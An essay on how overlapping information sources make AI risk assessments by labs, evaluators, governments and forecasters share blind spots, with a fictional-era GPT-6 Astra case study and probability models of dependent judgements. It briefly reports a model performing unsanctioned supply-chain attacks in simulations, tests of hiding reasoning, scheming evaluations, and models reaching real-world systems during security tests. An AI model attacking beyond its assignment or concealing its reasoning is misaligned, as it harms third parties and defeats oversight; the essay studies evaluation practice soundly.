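# Correlated blind spots among AI labs, evaluators and governments

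## Who judges AI risk, and what they base it on

Most published judgements about how dangerous AI systems are come from the companies that build the most capable ones, outside groups that test them, government institutes, and forecasters. Companies use these judgements to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards, and governments use them to decide what to require. When several assessors reach the same verdict, how much they confirm one another depends on where each got its information. If they all relied on the same flawed evidence, they can make the same mistake, and each additional verdict adds very little.

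An assessor's *information diet* is the set of benchmarks, papers, feeds, people and tools it uses to form its view of a risk. A *common source* is an input that several assessors rely on. A flaw in a common source can produce *correlated errors*, meaning that assessors make mistakes on the same questions, in the same direction, more often than they would by chance. At worst, the result is a *shared blind spot*, a hazard that several assessors missed for the same reason even though people could have known about it at the time.

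### The assessors

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models and test them before release. They publish a *system card* with each major release, which describes the model's test results and safeguards. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on training data, the company's own use of the model, its biological, chemical and cyber capabilities, and how much it could speed up AI research.

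Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the labs that test the labs' models. METR measures the length of tasks a model can complete on its own, Apollo Research tests whether models scheme against their developers, Irregular tests hacking ability, and SecureBio tests knowledge of dangerous biology. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three forms of this work: outside teams run their own tests, outside reviewers check the lab's methods, and subject experts try the model on tasks from their field. The results appear in a report, a summary in the lab's system card, or both.

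Government institutes do similar testing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation in the science and technology ministry, and its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both work with OpenAI under voluntary agreements, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). They publish some results and share others privately with the lab. In 2025 AISI gave OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse.

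Forecasters estimate future events as probabilities, dates or scenarios. Some, such as the Forecasting Research Institute, survey panels of specialists and experienced forecasters. Official bodies can also make forecasts. For example, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) projects the threat from AI-assisted attackers up to 2028 in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026).

### The vocabulary of testing

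An *evaluation* is a procedure for finding out what a model can do or tends to do. It may be a few days of supervised work by experts or a *benchmark*, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. ExploitBench, one of the benchmarks in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), contains 41 known security flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives the flawed code and the repair, and tries to turn the flaw into a working attack, or *exploit*. A grader checks for 16 signs of progress, up to the ability to run any code the attacker chooses, and the model's score is its average over the 41 flaws.

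Because everyone runs the same tasks, anyone can compare scores across models and testers, but a defect in the tasks also affects everyone's results. If a model's training data included the tasks or their solutions, a problem researchers call *contamination*, every tester who runs the benchmark will overrate the model.

Many cyber tests are *capture-the-flag exercises*, a format that comes from hacking competitions. The organisers hide a secret string, the flag, where only a successful break-in can reach it, so producing the string proves the break-in. ExploitGym, an academic benchmark, has 869 such challenges. It also requires an AI judge to confirm that the model used the intended flaw and not a shortcut.

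No score settles by itself whether a model is dangerous. For that, labs write *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which they commit in advance to stronger safeguards. OpenAI's rulebook, the Preparedness Framework, has a High and a Critical threshold. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws (*zero-days*) of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and build working exploits for them without human help.
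- It can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking hardened targets, from start to finish, when a user gives it only a general goal.

"Hardened" here means equipped with extra defences. The rule doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how much defence makes a target hardened. A lab's rating therefore depends on how it interprets both its own wording and the test results.

### One judgement, from test to warning

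GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is the first model the company has rated Critical in cybersecurity. The history of that rating shows how material passes between assessors.

OpenAI assessed Astra partly with four public benchmarks, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which other assessors can also use. It added two internal benchmarks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that contamination had inflated the score. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it then built a new version from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. In-house experts also had Astra try to exploit a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. They supervised it but gave it no ideas, and it produced working exploits for both.

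In biology, OpenAI took both a test and the expert scores used to set its warning level from SecureBio. The test, one of OpenAI's four for the High threshold, consists of 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. SecureBio had put its questions to 36 virology experts, who averaged 22.1%, with the 78th percentile at 30.8%. OpenAI rounded 30.8% to 31%, treated it as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and counts any higher score by a model as a warning sign. OpenAI reported 55.8% for Astra, or 63.1% if refusals count as correct answers. SecureBio then ran the test on a pre-release version of Astra and got 57.8%, excluding refused questions.

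The system card includes both sets of figures, one as the lab's own result and the other as an external evaluation. Comparing them would probably reveal a mistake by one team in running the model. But both teams used SecureBio's questions, so the comparison can't show whether those questions measure what an attacker would need.

The card also includes Irregular's work, so it is already a joint product when outsiders read it. The firm used three suites of its own. In the largest, FrontierCyber, the model gets a goal on real, current software or hardware in which nobody has planted a flaw. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra succeeded on 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both of OpenAI's conditions for Critical concern hardened systems, so on that point the rating relies on the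 lab's in-house sessions, and the two assessors were not simply repeating each other's findings.

Labs give evaluators the model, and often more. In its 2025 account, OpenAI said it had shared early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards, selected results from its own evaluations and, for some groups, the model's written reasoning. The company reviews and approves what evaluators publish, and it offers to pay them, though payment never depends on the result. It expects outside assessments to "protect against blind spots". The selected results probably help evaluators decide what to test, but they may also pass on the lab's idea of where the danger lies. Outside researchers' access remains in dispute. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described a pilot scheme that looked much more restrictive than the "employee level" access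 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised them.

AISI tested the same model, GPT-6 Astra, several times. Before release, it examined how far the model could control or hide its reasoning and whether it would attack targets outside its assignment. OpenAI summarized the first test in the system card, and AISI described the second in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The second test used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the entire setting, so an AI model supplied part of the test.

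On 1 December, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a *cyber range*, a mock company network for practising attacks. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range's security design had been reviewed and its builders left no deliberate way in. Both Astra models broke in on every completed run. AISI built the range in consultation with the NCSC, independently of OpenAI's benchmarks. But it still depended on OpenAI for the models, and it tested them with their cyber safeguards off, a condition that OpenAI controls.

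The results finally reach the people who act on them. By 2 December, the NCSC had published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warned that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". On that day, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported AISI's result alongside the NCSC's call for organisations to reassess their resilience. The story shows two public bodies in agreement, one of which had advised the other on the test. The maker of the models had also announced its own Critical rating three months earlier. The NCSC belongs to an intelligence agency and collects reports of real incidents, so its warning may well rest on more than AISI's test, but it is hard for outsiders to tell how much more. A forecaster estimating the date or probability of AI-driven attacks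 would probably start with the same published results, usually without access to the model.

### The document that governments share

Most governments have no institute like AISI. The *International AI Safety Report* collects the evidence in one place for all governments, whether or not they have one. World leaders mandated the report at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February 2026. It synthesises existing research and makes no policy recommendations. A team of more than 30 people, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote it with full discretion over the content. Outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to a panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, a group of senior advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society.

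All four kinds of assessor contributed to the document. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were among the industry reviewers. The writing group included Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. AISI staff served in the secretariat, and the writers drew on new forecasts and scenarios from the Forecasting Research Institute and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). This breadth is a real advantage because many readers with different interests, including nominees from China, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, had a chance to catch mistakes. But a minister who uses the document as a second opinion on a lab or an institute is reading something those same organisations helped to prepare.

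### The argument

The worry about correlated blind spots can be set out as three premises and a conclusion.

1. The assessors' information diets overlap.
2. The overlap makes their errors correlated.
3. No one with a different diet reliably supplies what is missing.

Therefore the assessors' agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests, and some risks will escape all of them.

The number of outside opinions on AI risk will probably grow. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with third-party evaluators. News From The States (2026) reports in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits. If the argument is right, the additional opinions will not add a proportionate amount of new evidence.

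Critics of the present system have mostly made a different complaint, about who controls the assessors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) rests on the charge that safety claims depend entirely on evaluations that companies produce or on vendors that companies choose. The word "entirely" is hard to reconcile with AISI's cyber range. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) comes closer to the problem of blind spots when it warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could easily miss the most consequential ways in which harm arises. The argument from diets would hold even if every assessor were honest and independent of the labs, as long as they all read the same things.

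The easiest premise to check is that AI labs, evaluators and governments rely on overlapping inputs. The Astra case shows inputs passing from one organization to another, but it covers only one model from one lab, so it can't show how common this is. Better evidence comes from comparing the benchmarks that labs and evaluators run, the papers and feeds they read, and the people they hire, and from checking how much they now use the same AI models to make their assessments.

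Overlap in people and evidence does not by itself show that errors are correlated. People who share accurate information agree because they are right, and a common benchmark does no harm on questions that it measures well. The mathematics of dependent judgements shows how much is lost if errors do coincide. Research on how groups handle shared information, and the record of forecasts about AI, provide evidence on whether they coincide in practice. Shared errors can produce undue alarm as well as complacency, for example when everyone relies on a contaminated benchmark that overstates what models can do.

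The claim that nobody fills the gap is the easiest of the three to refute, since one assessor with good sources of its own could disprove it. Irregular's suites and AISI's range are obvious candidates, though catching one hazard would not make either of them reliable. Cases in which everyone missed the same hazard support the claim. The testing incidents of summer 2026 may be one such case. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations. Warnings from an outsider that the others then took up would weaken the claim, as would any practical method of making assessors less dependent.

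No published study appears to have measured every step from what assessors read to the hazards they miss, so each premise needs its own evidence. If an outsider reliably supplies what the other assessors lack, agreement among those others is still weaker evidence than it seems, but it no longer follows that some risks will escape everyone.

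## How much agreement is worth when judgements are not independent

Suppose three organisations test the same model, and each reports that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Each is four times as likely to report this if it is true as if it is false. For a reader who initially thought the danger was as likely to be real as not, the first report raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If the other two organisations investigated independently, their reports raise the odds to 64 to 1 (4 × 4 × 4), or 98.5%. If they only repeated the first report, the odds stay at 4 to 1. Multiplying the odds in that case would be *double counting*, or treating reports that rest on one source as separate evidence.

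When some reports are copies, the larger side of a dispute can even have the weaker evidence. Suppose two more organisations investigate separately and find no danger, and each report is as reliable as the first. Together they count 16 to 1 against the danger, while the three copies count only 4 to 1 for it, so the odds end at 4 to 1 against. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) reached a similar conclusion about laypeople choosing between rival experts. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, he argued that a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of one another.

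### Independence, given the truth

Multiplying the odds is valid only if the reports are *conditionally independent*, meaning that once you know the truth, one assessor's report doesn't help you predict another's. Suppose two assessors, X and Y, are judging whether a model is dangerous. If it is, learning that X called it dangerous must not change the probability that Y does too. The same must hold if the model is harmless.

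The words "given the truth" matter because accurate assessors agree with each other. Barnett (2019), in *Belief Dependence*, imagines two students, Beth and Chad, who each get five out of six yes-or-no logic questions right. They will give the same answer at least two thirds of the time, even if they have never met, because both are usually right. A high rate of agreement is therefore no sign that anyone copied. Their shared mistakes are more revealing. They are both wrong on one question in 36 if they work independently, but on one in six if Chad copies all of Beth's answers.

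Disagreement does not prove independence either. In another of Barnett's cases, Chad rolls a die before each answer. He copies Beth unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite answer. They disagree on a sixth of the questions, and Chad is still right more often than not. But someone who has already seen Beth's answer learns from Chad's only whether he rolled a six.

Assessors' judgements can be correlated even if the assessors have no contact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that people who vote in secret cannot influence one another's votes, but their votes will still be correlated if they have seen the same evidence or learned the same methods. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, give the example of jurors who think better of a defendant on sunny days. Even if you already know that the defendant is innocent,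 the first juror's vote to acquit tells you that the weather is probably good, and so that the second juror will probably acquit too.

If you also knew the weather, you would learn nothing more about the second vote from the first. In general, when assessors don't influence one another, their opinions are independent once you know all their common causes. But someone reading safety reports usually doesn't know whether the evidence behind them was misleading, so for that reader the reports remain dependent.

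### What a majority can do

The French mathematician Condorcet published the best-known result about independent judgements in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a yes-or-no question, and each member has the same probability of being right, which is above one half. If the members are right or wrong independently of one another, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and the probability approaches 100% as the group grows. When each member is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a group of three, 92% in a group of 11 and 98% in a group of 25. In a large group, the share of correct votes is likely to be close to 70%, so it is very unlikely to fall below half.

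Ladha (1992) showed that Condorcet's conclusion about very large groups still holds for correlated votes if the average correlation is small enough. The majority is less reliable if all the voters face the same misleading evidence.

Dietrich and Spiekermann model dependent judgements by dividing problems into easy and hard ones. On an easy problem, the evidence and circumstances favour the truth, and each person is right with a probability above one half, say 80%. On a hard problem, the evidence and circumstances are misleading, and that probability falls below one half, say to 20%. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches the proportion of problems that are easy.

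Suppose 90% of problems are easy. A single assessor is then right 74% of the time, a majority of three 82% and a majority of 11 89%, but no group can do better than 90%. Adding assessors makes a wrong answer on the hard problems more likely, raising the error rate from 80% for one assessor to 99% for a majority of 11. A large group can therefore be nearly unanimous on the questions it gets wrong.

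If most problems were hard, larger groups would do worse overall. Dietrich and Spiekermann think this is unlikely to last, because anyone who noticed that they were usually wrong could reverse every opinion. But people can notice this only if they learn whether their judgements were right, and those who judge rare catastrophes seldom do.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved a similar result for jurors who all see the same body of evidence, which they consider common in expert panels. As the jury grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, so even a very large jury may be unable to meet a strict standard of proof. For example, if a certain kind of file misleads its readers 5% of the time, a regulator can't become 99% sure of a model's safety by sending such a file to more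 reviewers.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, realistic decisions almost never satisfy both conditions of Condorcet's theorem, independence and competence, because votes have common causes, such as shared evidence. The votes would be independent if we considered only cases in which all those causes are the same. But in some of those cases the shared evidence would be misleading, and the voters would fail the competence condition because they would be wrong more often than right.

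### What an average is worth

Forecasters often give a number, such as a probability or a date, and their readers take the average. Independence helps here because one forecaster's overestimate may cancel another's underestimate.

Suppose *n* assessors estimate the same quantity. Their errors average zero, all have the same variance *v* (a measure of their typical size), and have the same correlation *r* between every pair. If the errors are independent, the variance of the average is *v*/*n*. If they are correlated, it is larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, because each error partly repeats the others. To find how many independent assessors would do equally well, set the two variances equal and solve for the number of independent assessors:

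effective number of opinions = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The formula comes from *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985). As *n* grows, the effective number of independent judgements approaches 1/*r* but never exceeds it.

| Correlation between errors | 3 assessors | 5 assessors | 10 assessors | Any number of assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
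| 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.3 | below 10 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.1 | below 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | below 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.19 | 1.22 | below 1.25 |

If assessors' judgements have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, no number of assessors is worth more than two independent ones. Three assessors are already worth one and a half independent ones, so a hundred more would add the equivalent of less than half an independent assessor.

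Adding a less accurate assessor with different errors may be better than adding another good one with similar errors. Suppose the first assessor's errors have a variance of 1. Averaging in an equally accurate second assessor, whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the first's, reduces the variance of the average's error to 0.9. A second assessor with a variance of 1.5 and uncorrelated errors would reduce it to about 0.63. Hogarth (1978), which Broomell and Budescu (2009) discuss in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, made the general point that an extra expert is more valuable if they lower the average correlation in the group, and that picking the most accurate individuals can be a worse strategy.

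Applying the formula requires knowing *r*, which published figures on agreement between experts don't provide. Broomell and Budescu collect several such figures. In one study, 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine used the same five pieces of information to forecast how many pages it would sell each year. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting.

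With *r* = 0.60, the *Time* staff would be worth only 1.6 independent forecasters. But these correlations are between forecasts, not between their errors. If the staff had any skill, their forecasts rose and fell together partly because sales did. To find the correlation between errors, you first have to subtract the true value from each forecast. You can do that for magazine sales and for the test questions researchers use to compare AI models, but not yet for a catastrophe that may or may not happen in 2030.

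The formula also leaves out constant errors. If every assessor underestimates a risk by the same amount, their average estimate is too low by that amount, but the correlation between their errors can still be zero.

Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, examined formal expert forecasts whose outcomes later became known and found that agreement between experts did not predict how well a panel performed. Dependence between the experts' central estimates worsened panels' statistical accuracy but reduced their average percentage error. Some individual errors were also enormous, so averages may converge slowly or not at all. The formula is a good guide to how much correlated errors reduce a panel's accuracy when errors are moderate in size, but it doesn't justify using agreement as a measure of a panel's quality.

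### What it takes for everyone to miss a hazard

When several people look for a hazard, one success may be enough. If the worry is that they will all miss it, the relevant measure is how often they fail together, not an average.

Suppose five assessors each miss 20% of hazards. If their misses are independent, all five miss the same hazard with probability 0.2⁵, which is 0.032%, or about one hazard in 3,000.

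If five assessors each miss 20% of hazards independently, all five miss the same hazard about 0.03% of the time. Now suppose they all rely on one source, such as a benchmark, that contains no sign of danger for 10% of hazards. All five miss those hazards, and each independently misses 11.1% of the rest. Each assessor still misses 20% of hazards overall, so their individual records look the same as before, but the share of hazards that all five miss rises to about 10%, roughly 300 times as high.

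The correlation between any two assessors' misses in this example is only 0.44. By the formula for averages, the five are worth 1.8 independent assessors, which is poor, but this figure doesn't capture the risk that all five miss. The variance of an average depends only on how assessors are related in pairs, while the probability that all five miss also depends on how their misses are related in larger groups.

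Suppose instead that there is no common source that can fail completely, but some hazards are harder to see than others. For 16.5% of hazards, each assessor has an 80% chance of missing the hazard, and for the rest, an 8.1% chance. Given a hazard's difficulty, the misses are independent. The individual miss rate and the correlation between pairs of assessors are then the same as in the common-source example.

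| | Independent misses | Common source silent for 10% of hazards | Some hazards harder to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each assessor misses | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Correlation between two assessors | 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| A majority of five misses | 5.8% | 11% | 16% |
| All five miss | 0.032% | 10% | 5.4% |
| All of twenty miss | almost never | 10% | 0.2% |

If a majority vote decides, relying on a common source that omits some hazards does less damage than having hazards that are hard to see, but if one warning is enough, it does more damage, and the gap widens as the group grows. A group of twenty will nearly always include someone who sees a hazard that is hard to see, but not if all twenty rely on a source that omits it. An estimate of the correlation between pairs of assessors can't distinguish these situations. Distinguishing them requires the rate at which all the assessors miss together,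 or at least some idea of how often their common source fails.

Independence also affects how reassuring it is when no assessor raises an alarm. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and that assessors never give false alarms. If one assessor finds nothing, the chance falls to 4.8%. If five independent assessors find nothing, it falls to less than 0.01%. If the five rely on the common source in the example, it falls only to 2.4%.

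Adding a sixth assessor who uses the same source would leave the rate at which everyone misses a hazard at 10%. Adding one who uses a separate source would halve it to 5%, even if that assessor missed half of all hazards. This arithmetic underlies the third premise of the argument about blind spots, that no one with different sources reliably supplies what is missing. A single outsider can help a lot without being very reliable, as long as the others take the outsider's warning seriously. The example leaves out false alarms, which the others would in practice have to tell apart from real warnings.

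These figures are invented, and the real rates could be better or worse. But they show that we can know each assessor's record, and even compare assessors in pairs, and still know almost nothing about the risk of a shared blind spot.

### Whether a dependent assessor can still add evidence

So far we have assumed that evaluators copy judgements exactly. Real evaluators usually examine the judgements they adopt, and philosophers disagree about how much difference this makes. Goldman's argument for discounting dependent opinions runs as follows.

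1. A report supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false.
2. Once you know what X believes, Y's agreement therefore adds support only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.
3. Someone who takes over X's opinions uncritically is just as likely to agree in either case.
4. So the agreement of such a person adds nothing to X's opinion.

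Goldman's examples are a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and a rumour you hear from several people who all got it from the same source. A follower's agreement is worthless as evidence even if they adopt only 80% or 40% of the guru's opinions, as long as the percentage is the same for the guru's true opinions as for the false ones. Goldman calls such a follower a "non-discriminating reflector".

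In *When experts disagree* (2006), David Coady accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but he rejects Goldman's reason, which is that opinions add nothing when they are not independent. Coady argues that this principle is not true in general, that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption, and that Goldman's examples of the guru and the rumour are unconvincing.

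The first two steps follow from the rules of probability. The third is easier to dispute if it is meant to describe actual followers. People often decide whether to repeat a rumour by how plausible it sounds. If these judgements are even slightly better than chance, a rumour that many people have repeated has passed many weak tests, and hearing it again is some evidence that it is true. Goldman's calculation is still correct for people who repeat true and false rumours equally readily, but it doesn't show how many such people there are.

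Jennifer Lackey (2013) went further, arguing that no notion of dependence makes the principle true among *epistemic peers*, people with equal evidence and equal ability on the question. Barnett, replying to Lackey, presents her argument as a dilemma. If Chad takes his answer from Beth, either he uses some judgement in doing so or he doesn't.

If he used judgement in agreeing with Beth, he may have checked her answer, or at least considered whether she was generally reliable. In both cases his agreement seems to add some support. If he used no judgement, his agreement adds nothing, but he would also have copied Beth if she had been hopeless at logic. That is irrational, so he isn't Beth's peer, and the principle doesn't apply to him. Lackey concludes that we don't need a principle about dependence to explain what his opinion is worth in either case.

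One of Barnett's two replies is that "peer" can also mean someone who is equally likely to be right. Someone who blindly copies Beth is then her peer, because the two always give the same answers. In that case, we do need dependence to explain why the second answer is worthless.

Barnett's other reply doesn't depend on how we define a peer. Suppose millions of people judge the sex of chickens by how they strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody ever misapplies. Dawn goes by head movements, which works equally well. Dawn thinks a particular chicken is female, while the millions think it is male. Barnett argues that you should consider both equally likely. Each of the millions uses the method rationally and may have discovered it alone, but together they count as one opinion, because anyone who knew their method could have predicted that they would all agree. Evaluators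 who run the same flawless procedure on the same benchmark would be in much the same position, even if they never spoke.

Barnett therefore defines dependence by what you could have expected in advance. One person's belief depends completely on another's if, before learning what either thought, you could have been certain that the first would hold the belief given that the second did. This handles most of Lackey's cases. Suppose Chad checks Beth's answers and has a 50% chance of correcting any mistake. You couldn't have been sure that they would agree, so their agreement is worth something. If Beth is right five times in six and Chad never spoils a correct answer, his agreement raises the odds that she is right from 5:1 to 10:1. If he were as good as Beth and had solved the problem independently, it would have raised them to 25:1.

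If Chad only considers whether Beth is reliable and then copies her, his agreement is evidence that he trusts her. But if you already knew that he had examined her record and approved of it, you learn nothing new when he copies another answer. Similarly, if an institute approves an AI lab's testing methods and then restates the lab's results, its approval may be valuable, but it has not produced a second result.

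Part of Lackey's objection stands, since a person can rely on someone else's work and still add evidence. Goldman had allowed for this. In his account, Y may listen to X's reasons, think of objections that X never considered, find answers to them and end up agreeing. Y's opinion then adds evidence because Y might have caught X's mistake. Goldman's principle still holds in a narrower form, which is that agreement adds nothing when it would have come about whether or not the first opinion was right.

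A second opinion can also catch one kind of mistake but not another, as when OpenAI and SecureBio both put SecureBio's virology questions to GPT-6 Astra. For the same reason, it makes little sense to call an organisation independent in general. Barnett points out that dependence is a property of particular opinions, so a government institute might duplicate a lab's work on biological risks but provide entirely new evidence on hacking.

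When we don't know how assessors reached their conclusions, we need a default assumption about whether their judgements are independent. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, we may assume that one expert's holding an opinion makes another no more or less likely to hold it, once we take the truth into account. The number of experts who agree would then count as evidence. Goldman answered that people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person or group, even when they don't influence each other, so independence is a poor default.

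Goldman's answer seems better for AI risk, where assessors publish much of their work and read one another's. It gives a reason to doubt that their judgements are independent, but no estimate of how dependent they are. Without one, there is no more basis for treating every additional report as worthless than for counting each one in full.

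## How shared information becomes shared error

Assessors can turn shared information into a shared error even if each reasons perfectly well. They can do this by averaging their judgments, discussing them, watching what others decide, or citing one another's work.

### Averages that overweight common evidence

Suppose ten forecasters estimate how many months it will be until AI systems can carry out a certain kind of attack unaided. All ten have read the same published test, and each has also run a small test of their own. Each of the eleven tests gives the right answer plus an independent random error with a variance of 1. Each forecaster's two results are equally reliable, so each forecaster should average them, and all ten do.

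In the average of the ten forecasts, each private test has a weight of 1/20, and the private errors mostly cancel out, contributing 0.025 to the variance. The published test makes up half of every forecast and therefore half of the average, so its error contributes 0.25, for a total of 0.275. Someone who had all eleven results could give each a weight of 1/11 and get a variance of 0.091, a third as large. Adding forecasters barely reduces the variance of the average. With 100 of them it is 0.2525, while pooling all 101 tests would reduce it to 0.0099.

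This is the *shared-information problem*, in which an average of many judgements gives too much weight to what all the judges know. *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (Palley and Soll, 2019) analyses the problem and proposes a correction that also uses each judge's guess of the others' average. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) points out that this bias doesn't shrink as the crowd grows. If the published test is wrong by eight months, the average will be wrong by about four, however many forecasters join.

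Each of the ten does better by using the published test, which reduces the variance of an individual forecast from 1 to 0.5. But it nearly triples the variance of the group's average, which would be only 0.1 without the test. Da and Huang, in *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds*, found the same pattern on Estimize, a website where people forecast company earnings. Users who viewed more public information gave less weight to their own information, which improved their individual forecasts but made the consensus worse. Assessors who read more of one another's work could likewise improve their individual records while becoming less useful as a group.

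### Discussion of what everyone already knows

The ten forecasters could in principle solve the problem by meeting and sharing their private results. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested how well groups do this. They asked students to read about three invented candidates for student body president, then choose the best one in groups of four. Each candidate had 16 attributes, four of them unattractive. Candidate A had eight attractive attributes, and the others had four each.

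In some groups, every member read everything. In others, each member read all of A's unattractive attributes but only two of the eight attractive ones. In one version, each member also read all of B's attractive attributes but only some of the unattractive ones. The four members still had the complete profiles between them, and the researchers had warned each member that the others might have different information.

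When everyone had read all the information, 83% of groups chose A, compared with 18% when the information was scattered among members. In the version that favoured B, discussion raised individual support for B from 61% to 75%.

Part of the explanation is that a fact known to more people has more chances to come up. If each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four will come up 76% of the time, while a fact known to only one will come up 30% of the time. People also tend to argue for what they already prefer, and the scattered information had turned most members against A. In another version, Stasser and Titus divided the members' initial support between B and C, expecting the disagreement to bring out more information, but it didn't help.

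The researchers deliberately arranged the information to work against the best candidate, so the 18% figure does not estimate how often real committees fail. But the facts that groups neglect can be the ones that matter. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three choose which of two professors to nominate for a teaching award. The groups talked more about what everyone already knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

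Groups may overlook less when they believe a question has a provably correct answer, an idea that *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* tested with a murder mystery. Few questions about catastrophic risk have such an answer.

### Copying verdicts

Assessors who never meet can still see what others have decided. An *informational cascade* occurs when it is rational for someone to ignore their own information and follow the people before them. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how this can happen even if nobody cares about fitting in.

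To apply their model to AI, suppose regulators decide one after another whether to allow a system that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each runs a private test that is right 70% of the time and can see earlier regulators' decisions but not their test results.

1. The first regulator follows her own test.
2. The second can infer what the first test showed. If his own test agrees with it, he makes the same decision. If it doesn't, the evidence is evenly balanced and he tosses a coin.
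3. If both allowed the system, the third allows it too, even if her own test says it is unsafe, because the two earlier decisions outweigh one test.
4. The fourth knows that the third would have allowed the system in any case, so the third decision tells him nothing. He is in the same position as the third regulator and does the same, as does everyone after him.

Two initial refusals start a cascade of refusals in the same way. The chance that a cascade will have started is 79% after two regulators, and it is almost certain after ten. About a quarter of cascades lead to the wrong decision, so a very long line of regulators ends up right only 75% of the time. That is hardly better than one regulator alone and far below the 98% for a majority vote of 25 regulators who decide independently.

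Cascades are also fragile. People can work out that the consensus is based on very few tests, so a small amount of new public evidence may reverse it. By contrast, conformity due to punishment or to the practical benefits of doing what others do becomes harder to break the longer it lasts. If the regulators published their test results as well as their decisions, contrary results would accumulate and eventually correct a mistake. Labs and evaluators publish many results, so pure cascades are probably less common among them than among people who see only their verdicts.

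### Citations that make a claim look stronger

Published evidence can correct a mistake only if people read it and pass it on. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) followed one medical claim through the literature. The claim was that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, muscle fibres produce β amyloid and are injured by it. β amyloid is a protein that also accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg found 242 papers that discussed the claim and 675 citations supporting their statements about it.

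Four papers with favourable experimental data, all from the same laboratory, received 94% of the 214 citations to the main experimental evidence. Six papers whose data weakened or contradicted the claim received the other 6%. Two of those six also came from that laboratory, so other researchers were not simply favouring its work.

Review articles then amplified the claim without adding data. Greenberg counted every chain of supporting citations between papers, and four reviews by one research group lay on 95% of these chains. Earlier papers had also suggested that the protein might build up before other damage appeared, and some later papers cited them as having shown that it did. Of 37 citations on this point, nine led to papers that didn't discuss it.

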